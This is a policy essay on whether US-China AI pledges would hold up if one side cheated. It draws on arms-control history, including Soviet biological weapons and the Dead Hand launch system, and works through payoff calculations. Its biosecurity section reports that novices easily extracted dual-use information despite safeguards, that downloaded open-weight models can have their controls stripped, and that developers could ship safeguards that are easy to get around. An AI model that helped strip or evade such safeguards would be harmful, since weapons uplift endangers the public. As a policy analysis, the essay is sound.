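SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in the mid-1980s that timely detection of significant violations was the only workable standard for verification. It traced this standard to a belief that small changes matter little when both sides already have huge arsenals. Opponents of that belief thought even a marginal lead was valuable, so they wanted stricter verification. Disputes about verification often stemmed from disagreement over how much a small advantage was worth, and the same is true of AI.

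Governments do not always base their responses on military significance either. START, a 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, barred both sides from adding warheads to existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads and declared it a new type. Podvig and Woolf calculate that this let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red-painted box on the container. Yet the United States had earlier spent six years demanding that the Soviet Union tear down a radar of doubtful military value.

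### Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what a country should do after it detects a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) summarizes his argument that detection does not deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response. Iklé also predicted that the injured country might hesitate to punish a breach if doing so endangered a more promising policy. In March 1987 the Reagan administration said that compliance with existing treaties was essential for new ones. Nine months later it signed the INF Treaty, although the Soviet Union had not dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the administration considered a violation of the ABM Treaty.

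Iklé distinguished a restorative response to a violation, which returns both sides to where they would have been without the treaty, from a punitive one, which leaves the cheater worse off than that. A restorative response deters poorly, because the cheater either gains or breaks even. A punitive response requires the faithful state to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

Returning to open racing can still be enough to deter cheating. In the 60-month pledge from the opening example, it made cheating unprofitable unless the cheating stayed hidden for more than 40 months. But suppose the cheater would get 3 a month from either compliance or open competition. If it gets 4 a month until discovery in month t, cheating yields 4t + 3(60 − t), or 180 + t, which always exceeds the 180 for compliance. A punishment that cut its payoff after discovery to 2 a month would deter it if discovery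 came within 30 months.

Germany wanted to be rid of the Versailles limits, and Russia may have wanted to be rid of its treaty limits too. In the Arms Control Wonk essay, Michael Krepon guesses that Russian generals wanted to regain missiles that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had bargained away. If so, the American withdrawal gave them what they wanted. But Gorbachev needed a treaty on long-range weapons, so Washington could make the radar's removal a condition of it.

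An AI pause that kept China permanently in second place would have the same weakness as Versailles. If Beijing preferred open competition, a threat to end the pause would do little to deter it from cheating. A cap that let China catch up would create the same problem in Washington.

### The violations nobody found

These four cases cannot show how often cheating succeeds, because the record leaves out violations that were never discovered. Those may include the worst ones. Even the known violations vary greatly. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed hidden far longer than the radar.

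The record may also make treaties look worse than they are, since a treaty that everyone keeps produces few case studies. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their sample skewed, because all four of their cases involve violations. They reply that few treaties have never been violated, but a treaty can suffer minor breaches and still serve its purpose.

Most of these accounts also come from the side that made the accusation, and a Chinese historian might choose four different cases. The Soviet Union complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had some technical merit. Russia also argued that land-based American missile defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles.

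### What changes with AI

Satellites and spies can find ships, radars and missiles, even if their tonnage or range is hard to verify. Japan's cruisers show that tonnage, the kind of measure R Street finds missing in AI, was unreliable, and nobody could see the 9M729's range by looking at it. AI research is more like the German violations that mattered most, which were weapon designs and military training. A hidden project's most valuable product might be a better training method, which its researchers could keep even if inspectors took away every chip.

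AI development also moves much faster than radar construction. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar about halfway through its construction at the latest. In the earlier example of a secret training run, the faithful state found the project four months after the model was ready. If such a model were militarily significant, verification would fail Nitze's test even though it eventually detected the violation. To pass, inspectors would have to spot the preparations, such as a large purchase of chips.

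None of the four breaches immediately made a response impossible. Britain and France could still have acted in 1936, a year after Hitler's open renunciation. AI may have thresholds after which no response would help, such as the escape of an uncontrollable system or a decisive lead. Both of Iklé's kinds of response would then come too late, and they could protect the faithful state only if fear of them had deterred the rival beforehand.

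A return to compliance would also be harder to prove under an AI pledge than it was with the radar. By February 1993 Russia had cut the radar's taller building from 19 storeys to five, and anyone with a satellite could check this. A government that agreed to delete a forbidden AI model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy, and its engineers would still know how to build another.

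## Limits on AI help with biological weapons, and the lesson of Biopreparat

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is probably the most alarming precedent for sceptics of AI pledges. The R Street Institute argues that states which obeyed the ban on these weapons held back while the Soviet Union built one of the largest programmes in history, and that they did not foresee the betrayal. The programme was enormous, but the United States had given up its own biological weapons before the ban existed, and it seems to have lost little by staying without them.

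### The renunciation and the secret expansion

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. The American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years but continued to study defences against biological attack.

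Britain, which had also given up its programme, was proposing a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two countries dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

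At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. At least seven plants stood in reserve for a major war. Leitenberg says they could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

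Military need explains only part of the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership who probably feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists said he had no personal interest in the weapons and wanted influence and research money.

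Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had really stopped. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which the secret police claimed that the American programme was continuing. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief for more than a year after Nixon's announcement by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a covert programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg later concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

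### How the secret came out

A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from the outside, and Smithson says that inspecting the inside barely helps. American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s was meagre and often dubious. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested several times, and in a declassified report, probably from 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviets had gone "far beyond what is allowed" by the treaties they had signed. The US government therefore suspected cheating, contrary to R Street's account, but did not know its extent.

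Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the organisation, defected in 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the defections of 1989 and 1992 with revealing the programme's full magnitude.

The United States and Britain protested privately in 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to close the programme, without success. Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme while he was denying it. His military officials also habitually lied to him.

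Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end the programme, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. In September that year Russia agreed to give American and British visitors access to its military laboratories, but it then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped the civilian sites move to peaceful work, and almost no weapons expertise or material seems to have spread to other countries. However, Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russia now officially says the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

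The full extent of the Soviet Union's violation stayed secret for more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and exposure did not reliably end the violation.

### What the United States lost by complying

Zilinskas takes the military danger seriously. Around 1970, Soviet planners expected a full-scale nuclear war to leave their country far worse off than the United States. Biological weapons could then have killed or sickened many of the American survivors and slowed American recovery. In a smaller war, the Soviet Union might have disabled the people at NATO's ports and airfields while leaving the facilities intact for its own troops. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for such attacks, partly because none knew what to prepare for. These scenarios are educated guesses, since the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed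 had never seen the war plans.

Leitenberg's evidence on delivery suggests a smaller gain. The Soviet military built its biological weapons for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and no evidence has emerged of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Although the programme had spent almost two decades developing new agents, its stockpiles in 1990 still held only the older kinds. In the late 1960s, some Soviet officers had doubted that the country needed biological weapons, given its growing nuclear strength. The programme also could not deter anyone, because it was illegal and secret.

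On this evidence, the Soviet weapons were a serious threat to Europe and China, which were within range, and a much smaller threat to American cities. An American biological arsenal would have done little about either threat, since it could not have immunised soldiers or warned hospitals of an attack. It could have deterred an attack by threatening retaliation in kind, but the United States could already threaten retaliation with thousands of nuclear weapons.

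A better argument for matching the Soviet biological arsenal is that a nuclear response to a limited biological attack might have been too extreme to be believable, and biological weapons would have given an American president a less drastic option. But conventional forces would also have provided one, and retaliation of any kind is of little use if the victim cannot tell an attack from a natural epidemic.

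Continuing the American programme might also have helped the Soviet one, by giving the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviets apparently copied weapon designs from carelessly published American reports.

A long violation adds to the restraint loss only if the faithful state loses something each month by complying. For the United States that monthly loss was close to zero and may have been negative, because the country saved the cost of a programme and the Soviet Union gained little from American restraint. Even 14 years of undetected cheating therefore added little to the restraint loss. The betrayal loss could have been terrible, since a biological war in Europe might have killed enormous numbers of people, but abandoning the convention would not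 have prevented such a war.

The lack of protection was a more important loss, but the convention did not cause it. The convention lets states develop vaccines, drugs and protective equipment, so NATO could have prepared much more thoroughly while keeping its promise. An offensive programme might have taught American defenders something about possible attacks that they could not have learned otherwise. But a weapons programme has to keep its work secret, so any such knowledge would have been hard to share with the hospitals and allied armies that needed it.

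The Soviet Union doesn't seem to have gained much either. It used thousands of its best biologists, killed some of its own citizens and spent years lying to governments whose help it increasingly needed. Yet the people who ran the programme gained money, rank and influence. A payoff matrix treats each state as a single player, so it can leave out cheating that benefits a group inside the government but harms the country as a whole.

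### Two promises about AI

Proposals to limit AI's role in biological weapons often combine two promises that would work very differently. Each government would promise to make sure that no AI model available to the public on its territory helps anyone make such a weapon, and also promise not to use AI in a weapons programme of its own.

| | Safeguards on public models | No AI in a state weapons programme |
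|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Individuals and small groups | The rival government |
| How the other state could check | Test the models | Spies, defectors or inspections |
| What the faithful state would gain by cheating too | Convenience for some users | Weapons that would not protect its people |

The two governments have shown more interest in the first. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as MacCarthy and Schonander report. Neither government has promised to put biological safeguards on its country's models.

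Defences against a lone attacker can be useless against a state programme, because a government has its own biologists and suppliers and can train an AI model without safeguards. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

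### What the safeguards do and what they cost

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block questions and answers that seem to concern weapons. They can also ban suspicious users or give vetted scientists a version with fewer restrictions.

Limits on AI help with biological weapons mainly burden people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, such as doctors, vaccine researchers and students. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day and ten of them come from someone who wants a weapon. If a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will stop nine dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier will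 mostly block innocent people. Vetting can spare professional researchers much of this trouble, but it does less for a curious teenager or a scientist at a small university abroad.

The safeguards are also far from reliable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses from AI models despite the safeguards. Developers do catch some worrying cases, such as five that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported dangerous work. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out that there are no legal guardrails against such misuse.

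### How much the models help

Computer-based tests suggest that AI can help beginners a great deal. In Zhang's study, people without specialist training answered biological questions about four times as accurately with AI as with the internet alone. On three of the four question sets with expert scores for comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But people who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it.

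Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher on five laboratory tasks that represented stages in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

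The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

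The models of mid-2025 were also much weaker than today's. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Some of the failures in the trial therefore came from the models' errors, which newer models would make less often. But the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

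Scientists may be more dangerous users than beginners, because they can recognise bad advice and already know how to work in a laboratory. The five cases that Anthropic described involved scientists. Developers now also test whether models can give scientists this kind of help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out on its own.

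Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as capable enough to need safeguards against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Nobody has shown how many attacks the safeguards prevent. They are probably still worth a good deal of inconvenience, because an attack could be catastrophic and the evidence that AI can help with one has become stronger since mid-2025.

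### When the rival drops its safeguards

Suppose China and the United States both promise to put safeguards on their public models, but one stops doing so. Its models then endanger both countries, because an attacker anywhere can use them and a contagious disease can cross borders. The faithful state can remove its own safeguards in response, but this won't undo the harm.

A simple calculation shows how little it would gain. Set each state's payoff at 0 when both keep their safeguards. If one state removes them, the expected harm to each country is 10. If the second state follows, the extra harm is e, which is less than 10 because many attackers already have the help they want. Removing safeguards is worth c to a state, because its users face fewer refusals and its developers may gain customers. The payoffs are

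R = 0

T = c − 10

S = −10

P = c − 10 − e.

The restraint loss, P − S, is c − e. With c at 0.5 and e at 1, it is −0.5, so the faithful state does better to keep its safeguards. If e is only 0.2, the restraint loss is 0.3. The state would then gain by dropping its safeguards, but it would recover only 0.3 of the 10 it lost when its rival cheated. The temptation to cheat first is −9.5 in both cases.

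As with blocking a model that fails a safety test, e is large if the faithful state has the stronger models and small if it is behind. The pledge is therefore most clearly self-standing for the United States while it leads. China would have less reason to keep the pledge after an American breach, but it would gain very little by dropping it.

Cheating would be hard to hide. Each government can buy access to the other country's public models, or download them, and check whether they answer dangerous questions. American and British testers have already examined Kimi K3's cyber abilities in this way. Such tests could expose cheating within weeks, whereas Biopreparat took 14 years to expose. A developer might fool the testers for longer with safeguards that look sound but are easy to get around.

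Open-weight models are a bigger problem than secret cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander say that stopping people who download such a model from removing the developer's controls is an unsolved technical problem. A government could in good faith require every developer to install safeguards and still allow the release of a model that soon circulates without them. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on a closed model may not keep an ability from attackers for much longer than that.

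American open models also pose this danger, and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged them for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander think China would regard pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. A narrower pledge might have a better chance. Each government could require developers to test a model for biological dangers before publishing its weights, and to withhold the weights if they found serious ones. Developers could also leave the most dangerous biological material out of a model's training data, although this might make the model less useful for medicine.

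### What Biopreparat implies for a state programme

The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the United States and China from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. A promise not to use AI for this purpose would therefore add little, except perhaps on research, which the convention's final text left out. Without such a promise, a government might claim that an AI model's designs for a weapon were only research until somebody began to build one.

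The Soviet case suggests that the faithful state would lose little by keeping such a promise, but AI might change two of the conditions that made the loss small. Soviet weapons were hard to deliver, and the United States gave the unpredictability of biological weapons as a reason for renouncing its own. If AI helped a government overcome these problems, its weapons would be more useful in war, which would greatly increase the betrayal loss. The restraint loss would increase only if the faithful state could protect itself by building similar weapons, and those weapons would still not cure people infected in an attack.

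AI could also make a programme smaller and therefore easier to hide. If the Soviet programme had employed 65,000 people throughout the 14 years before Pasechnik fled, it would have produced its first senior defector after about 900,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a programme with a tenth of the staff would take about 140 years to produce one. A single case can't give a reliable rate, and few of those 65,000 people knew enough to reveal the whole programme or could travel abroad. But spies and defectors would have fewer chances to expose a programme if AI did much of the work. Factories and weapons tests would still need people, so a programme would become easier to discover as it got closer to a usable weapon.

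After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden among its civilian laboratories and factories. Smithson argues that this disproved the common belief that biological inspections are useless. But Iraq had lost a war, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections that intrusive. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

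A promise from the rival's leader may not guarantee compliance either. Yeltsin told the American and British governments that he would close the Soviet programme, but his own military continued it. A Chinese or American president could make an equally firm promise about AI while knowing little about what a secret laboratory was doing.

### Defences worth keeping

A faithful state should therefore prepare as though its rival might be cheating. It can develop vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases, store protective equipment, improve the air filters in public buildings and watch for unusual outbreaks. AI can help with much of this, for example by speeding up the search for new treatments. These defences would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so they are worth having even if the rival keeps its promise.

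Some defensive researchers will need AI models without the usual safeguards, because a classifier that blocks questions about dangerous diseases will also block questions about how to treat them. A cheater could exploit this by describing its weapons laboratory as a vaccine project. Biopreparat similarly misled its own staff, telling scientists with low clearance that their work was purely defensive and revealing its real purpose only to those with higher clearance.

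A faithful state can help convince its rival that its biological work is defensive by publishing the results, declaring its laboratories and inviting foreign scientists to visit. It can also refuse to make more of a dangerous agent than any vaccine study would need. The Soviet minister's complaint in 1972 suggests that openness will not convince everyone, but secrecy would give a suspicious rival better reason to be afraid.

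The faithful state should make defection from the rival's programme as safe and attractive as it can, since the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek revealed Soviet weapons work that satellites had not detected. It also needs to protect whistleblowers at home. Soviet scientists who objected to their work had nobody they could safely tell, and an American or Chinese weapons programme could also begin with researchers who mainly wanted funding.

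## Human control of nuclear launch and of major military action

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch resembles biological safeguards in that a state gives up little by keeping it but could suffer terribly if its rival broke it. The two governments have also begun to discuss a much broader promise, that humans will take part in major military decisions. Depending on what "take part" means, a state that kept this promise while its rival broke it could lose battles.

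### What the leaders have said

The nuclear promise dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and it came with no inspectors or penalties. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, wrongly calls it a signed agreement.

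The United States had already made much the same promise without China. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to keep humans in control of every action critical to using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires human action, but it set no penalty for violations. China has no comparable law that outsiders know of, but since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which gives it less reason to launch in a hurry.

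The broader understanding rests on Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the White House's name for AI). According to AsiaOne, he then described the agreement more narrowly, saying it meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

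The official Chinese account doesn't confirm either version. Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. Bessent may have described a private understanding accurately, but Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking a pledge that Beijing has never published.

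Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has said which operations are "major" or what a person must do to be "involved". The nuclear statement is vague too. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation takes part in the decision but hardly controls it.

Checking compliance would be difficult even with good definitions. Satellites can count missile silos, but a launch system that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference could be a software setting, which a government could change back before inspectors arrived.

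### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

A state might automate nuclear launch in two ways. Its computers could fire when sensors report incoming missiles, before those missiles destroy its own. Or they could fire only after nuclear explosions, and only if the country's leaders seem to be dead.

The Soviet Union came close to the second kind with Perimeter, the system known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked:

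1. In a crisis, Soviet commanders could activate the system.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership.
3. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly over the country and radio launch commands to the surviving missiles.

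Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. If Hoffman's account is right, Perimeter would arguably have complied with the promise that Biden and Xi made 40 years later. Its defenders argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real.

An incident two years earlier shows why waiting matters. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

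Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But a machine programmed to launch when the satellites reported an attack would have started a nuclear war. Even if Perimeter had been in service, it would not have launched, because its sensors would have detected no explosions. The 1983 alarm is therefore strong evidence against automating launch on warning, but weaker evidence against automating retaliation.

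A designer could now program a computer with Petrov's rule about small attacks. That rule would not have helped in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. American officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. A designer could require that check too, but the next error might pass both tests. No AI has been trained on data from a real nuclear attack, because none has occurred since long-range missiles were developed. Hackers could also feed a warning system false data.

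Real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Then about 99 alarms in 100 will be false.

People make mistakes too, and an AI might reject a false alarm that a tired officer would believe. A state can use AI to check alarms without breaking the nuclear promise, as long as a person still decides whether to launch.

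### Why copying the cheater does not help

An automated launch system lets a state launch faster and gives it a better chance of retaliating if its leaders are killed. Speed mainly helps the side under attack. It is of little use in starting a war, because the attacker chooses the moment and its leaders can deliberate for weeks beforehand.

Assured retaliation can discourage an attack, but only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993. A government that secretly automates retaliation may reassure its own generals, but it gives up most of the deterrence that might justify the risk of automation.

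As a rough calculation, suppose each state would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, and each automated system has a 0.1% chance a year of starting one by mistake. Both states then lose an average of 1 point a year from each system, because the victim of a mistaken attack would retaliate. The table compares a system that deters nobody with one that lowers the chance of a deliberate attack on its owner by 0.15 percentage points a year, which is worth 1.5 points a year.

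| Average yearly payoff | System deters nobody | System deters some attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R, both keep human control | 0 | 0 |
| T, only this state automates | −1 | 0.5 |
| S, only the rival automates | −1 | −1 |
| P, both automate | −2 | −0.5 |
| Restraint loss (P − S) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Betrayal loss (R − S) | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, complying is always best. If the rival's computer fires missiles by mistake, the faithful state can't shoot them down by automating its own launches, and no threat of retaliation will deter a mistake. Automation would only add a second machine that could fail. The faithful state's restraint loss is therefore zero or negative for any system that gives it little extra protection.

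The betrayal loss of 1 point a year is an average. The faithful state would lose nothing in most years, but in one year it might lose its cities. That danger gives it a good reason to want the rival's promise, but not a reason to break its own.

The faithful state would still benefit from knowing that its rival had cheated. Otherwise, during a conventional war, it might bomb a command centre without realising that the loss of contact could help trigger a nuclear launch. If it knew about the machine, it could avoid such targets, announce missile tests in advance and cancel exercises that might look like an attack. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These could help them correct a false warning, but only if a person had time to listen before the machine fired.

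### Short warnings and small arsenals

The second column of the table shows the strongest case against the pledge. If automation prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes accidental wars, a state gains by automating whether or not its rival does, and the pledge becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

A government that feared a disarming first strike could conclude that waiting for a human to order a nuclear launch is too risky. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in half that time. Officers have to detect the launch, check it and reach their leader, who may then have only a few minutes to decide. The first missiles might kill the leader and destroy most of the country's weapons before anyone could order retaliation. AI that tracked mobile launchers or disrupted command networks would make the fear of such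 a strike more reasonable.

The fear is stronger in China, which has far fewer warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American stockpile at more than 5,000. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of each, China would have about 30 left and the United States about 250. American missile defences might then stop some of the 30. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving part of its force towards launching on warning. A person would still decide whether to launch, but with very little time.

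A frightened state can protect its ability to retaliate while leaving the launch decision to a person. It can put more warheads on submarines, move its land-based missiles around, build better-protected communications or let surviving officers give the order, as the Soviet Union did. These measures have drawbacks, since submarines are expensive and an officer with delegated authority might launch without good reason. But for a country with any weapons likely to survive an attack, automation would probably add little to them.

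A state's fear of a disarming strike also depends little on whether its rival keeps this promise. China might automate its launches because American sensors had become good at finding its missiles, even if every American launch still needed a president's order. The nuclear pledge could therefore fail even if neither state had cheated first. Confidence that enough weapons would survive an attack would protect the pledge, but the pledge cannot provide that confidence.

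The pledge looks worth keeping for the United States, whose submarines carry a large part of its deployed warheads, even if China breaks it. The same is probably true for China if the United States cheats, as long as Beijing trusts its forces to survive an attack. The pledge also has an advantage for China over limits on warheads, because it would not stop China from building more. AP notes that China has less motivation to accept such limits because its arsenal is so much smaller.

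The Shenzhen declaration at least gives the three nuclear powers a forum for defining human control. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.

### Combat in which seconds count

In conventional fighting, by contrast, a faster machine can win a battle, and the other side can restore the balance by copying it. Suppose 60 drones attack a ship within two minutes, and a sailor needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One sailor can approve 12 shots in that time and four can approve 48, so even with four sailors at least 12 drones get through. A defence that fires without waiting for approval could engage all 60.

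Militaries have another reason to let drones act alone. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which stops a drone that needs approval from striking but not one that can pick out its target without help. In cyber operations, an intruder's software might move through a network while the defender's staff are still reading the first alert.

Suppose drones that fire on their own win 60% of battles against drones that wait for approval, and evenly matched forces each win half. If its rival cheats, the faithful state's chance of winning a battle falls from 50% to 40%. It can regain those 10 points by automating too. Its restraint loss is positive, meaning it does worse by continuing to keep the pledge, unless the danger from its own automated weapons outweighs the 10 points. For states that care mainly about winning, this makes the pledge a prisoner's dilemma.

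During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified both planes as enemy missiles. Human crews operated the batteries but did not prevent the shootdowns, because they had little time and relied on the computers' output.

How much a faithful state would lose therefore depends on which decision the promise reserves for a person:

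| What a person must decide | Example | Loss from complying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to begin a major operation | A president orders a blockade | Close to none |
| When and where weapons may fire by themselves | A captain turns on automatic defence for ten minutes | Usually small |
| Every shot | A pilot approves each drone strike | Possibly whole battles |

Bessent's narrower wording fits the first row. Under it, a government could order an operation, let its drones choose all the targets afterwards, and still say a human had been involved in launching it. His broader wording, about "any military decisions", could extend to the last row. Existing American rules fall between these readings. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and a defence secretary can change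 it.

A faithful state could limit its losses by building and testing automatic modes but leaving them switched off. The pledge, as Bessent described it, doesn't forbid this. The state might then need only hours or days to respond to a breach, compared with months to restart a large training run. But its rival could also have automatic modes ready, and might switch them on just before an attack. Drones and air defences lost in the first hours of a war could matter a great deal, especially around Taiwan, where the United States would be fighting far from home.

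The pledge on major military action can also reduce the risk of nuclear war, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If automated weapons attacked them in a conventional battle, the victim might think a disarming nuclear strike had begun and retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state therefore benefits from keeping a person in charge of attacks on such targets even if its rival doesn't, and it benefits more than it would from most other restrictions on conventional weapons.

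### Bessent's claim about competition

Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. He is right about nuclear launch, because a state gains little advantage over its rival by letting a computer decide. He is also right about the decision to start a war, because leaders have their own reasons to keep that power and giving it to a machine doesn't make a state more competitive.

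The claim fails once fighting begins. If the promise requires human approval for individual attacks, it limits the AI that each military hopes will give it an advantage. Werbach doubts that either country would give up using AI to find and exploit unknown software flaws, recruit spies through persuasion or disrupt enemy AI systems. Bessent argues that a technological lead protects America from cyberattacks, which makes that defence part of the competition too.

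The understanding thus avoids competitive pressure mainly because it requires very little. Either country could safely keep a written version that covered only nuclear launch and the decision to begin a major operation, even if the other broke it. If the agreement also required human approval for each drone strike or cyberattack, a faithful state would need a way to know that its rival was waiting for approval too, and so far nobody has proposed one that would work during a battle.

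## How misreading the rival's payoffs changes the game

Whether a rival will keep a promise depends on what it wants. The payoff tables for AI pledges treat both states' payoffs as known, but each government has only a rough idea of its own and a much rougher idea of the other's.

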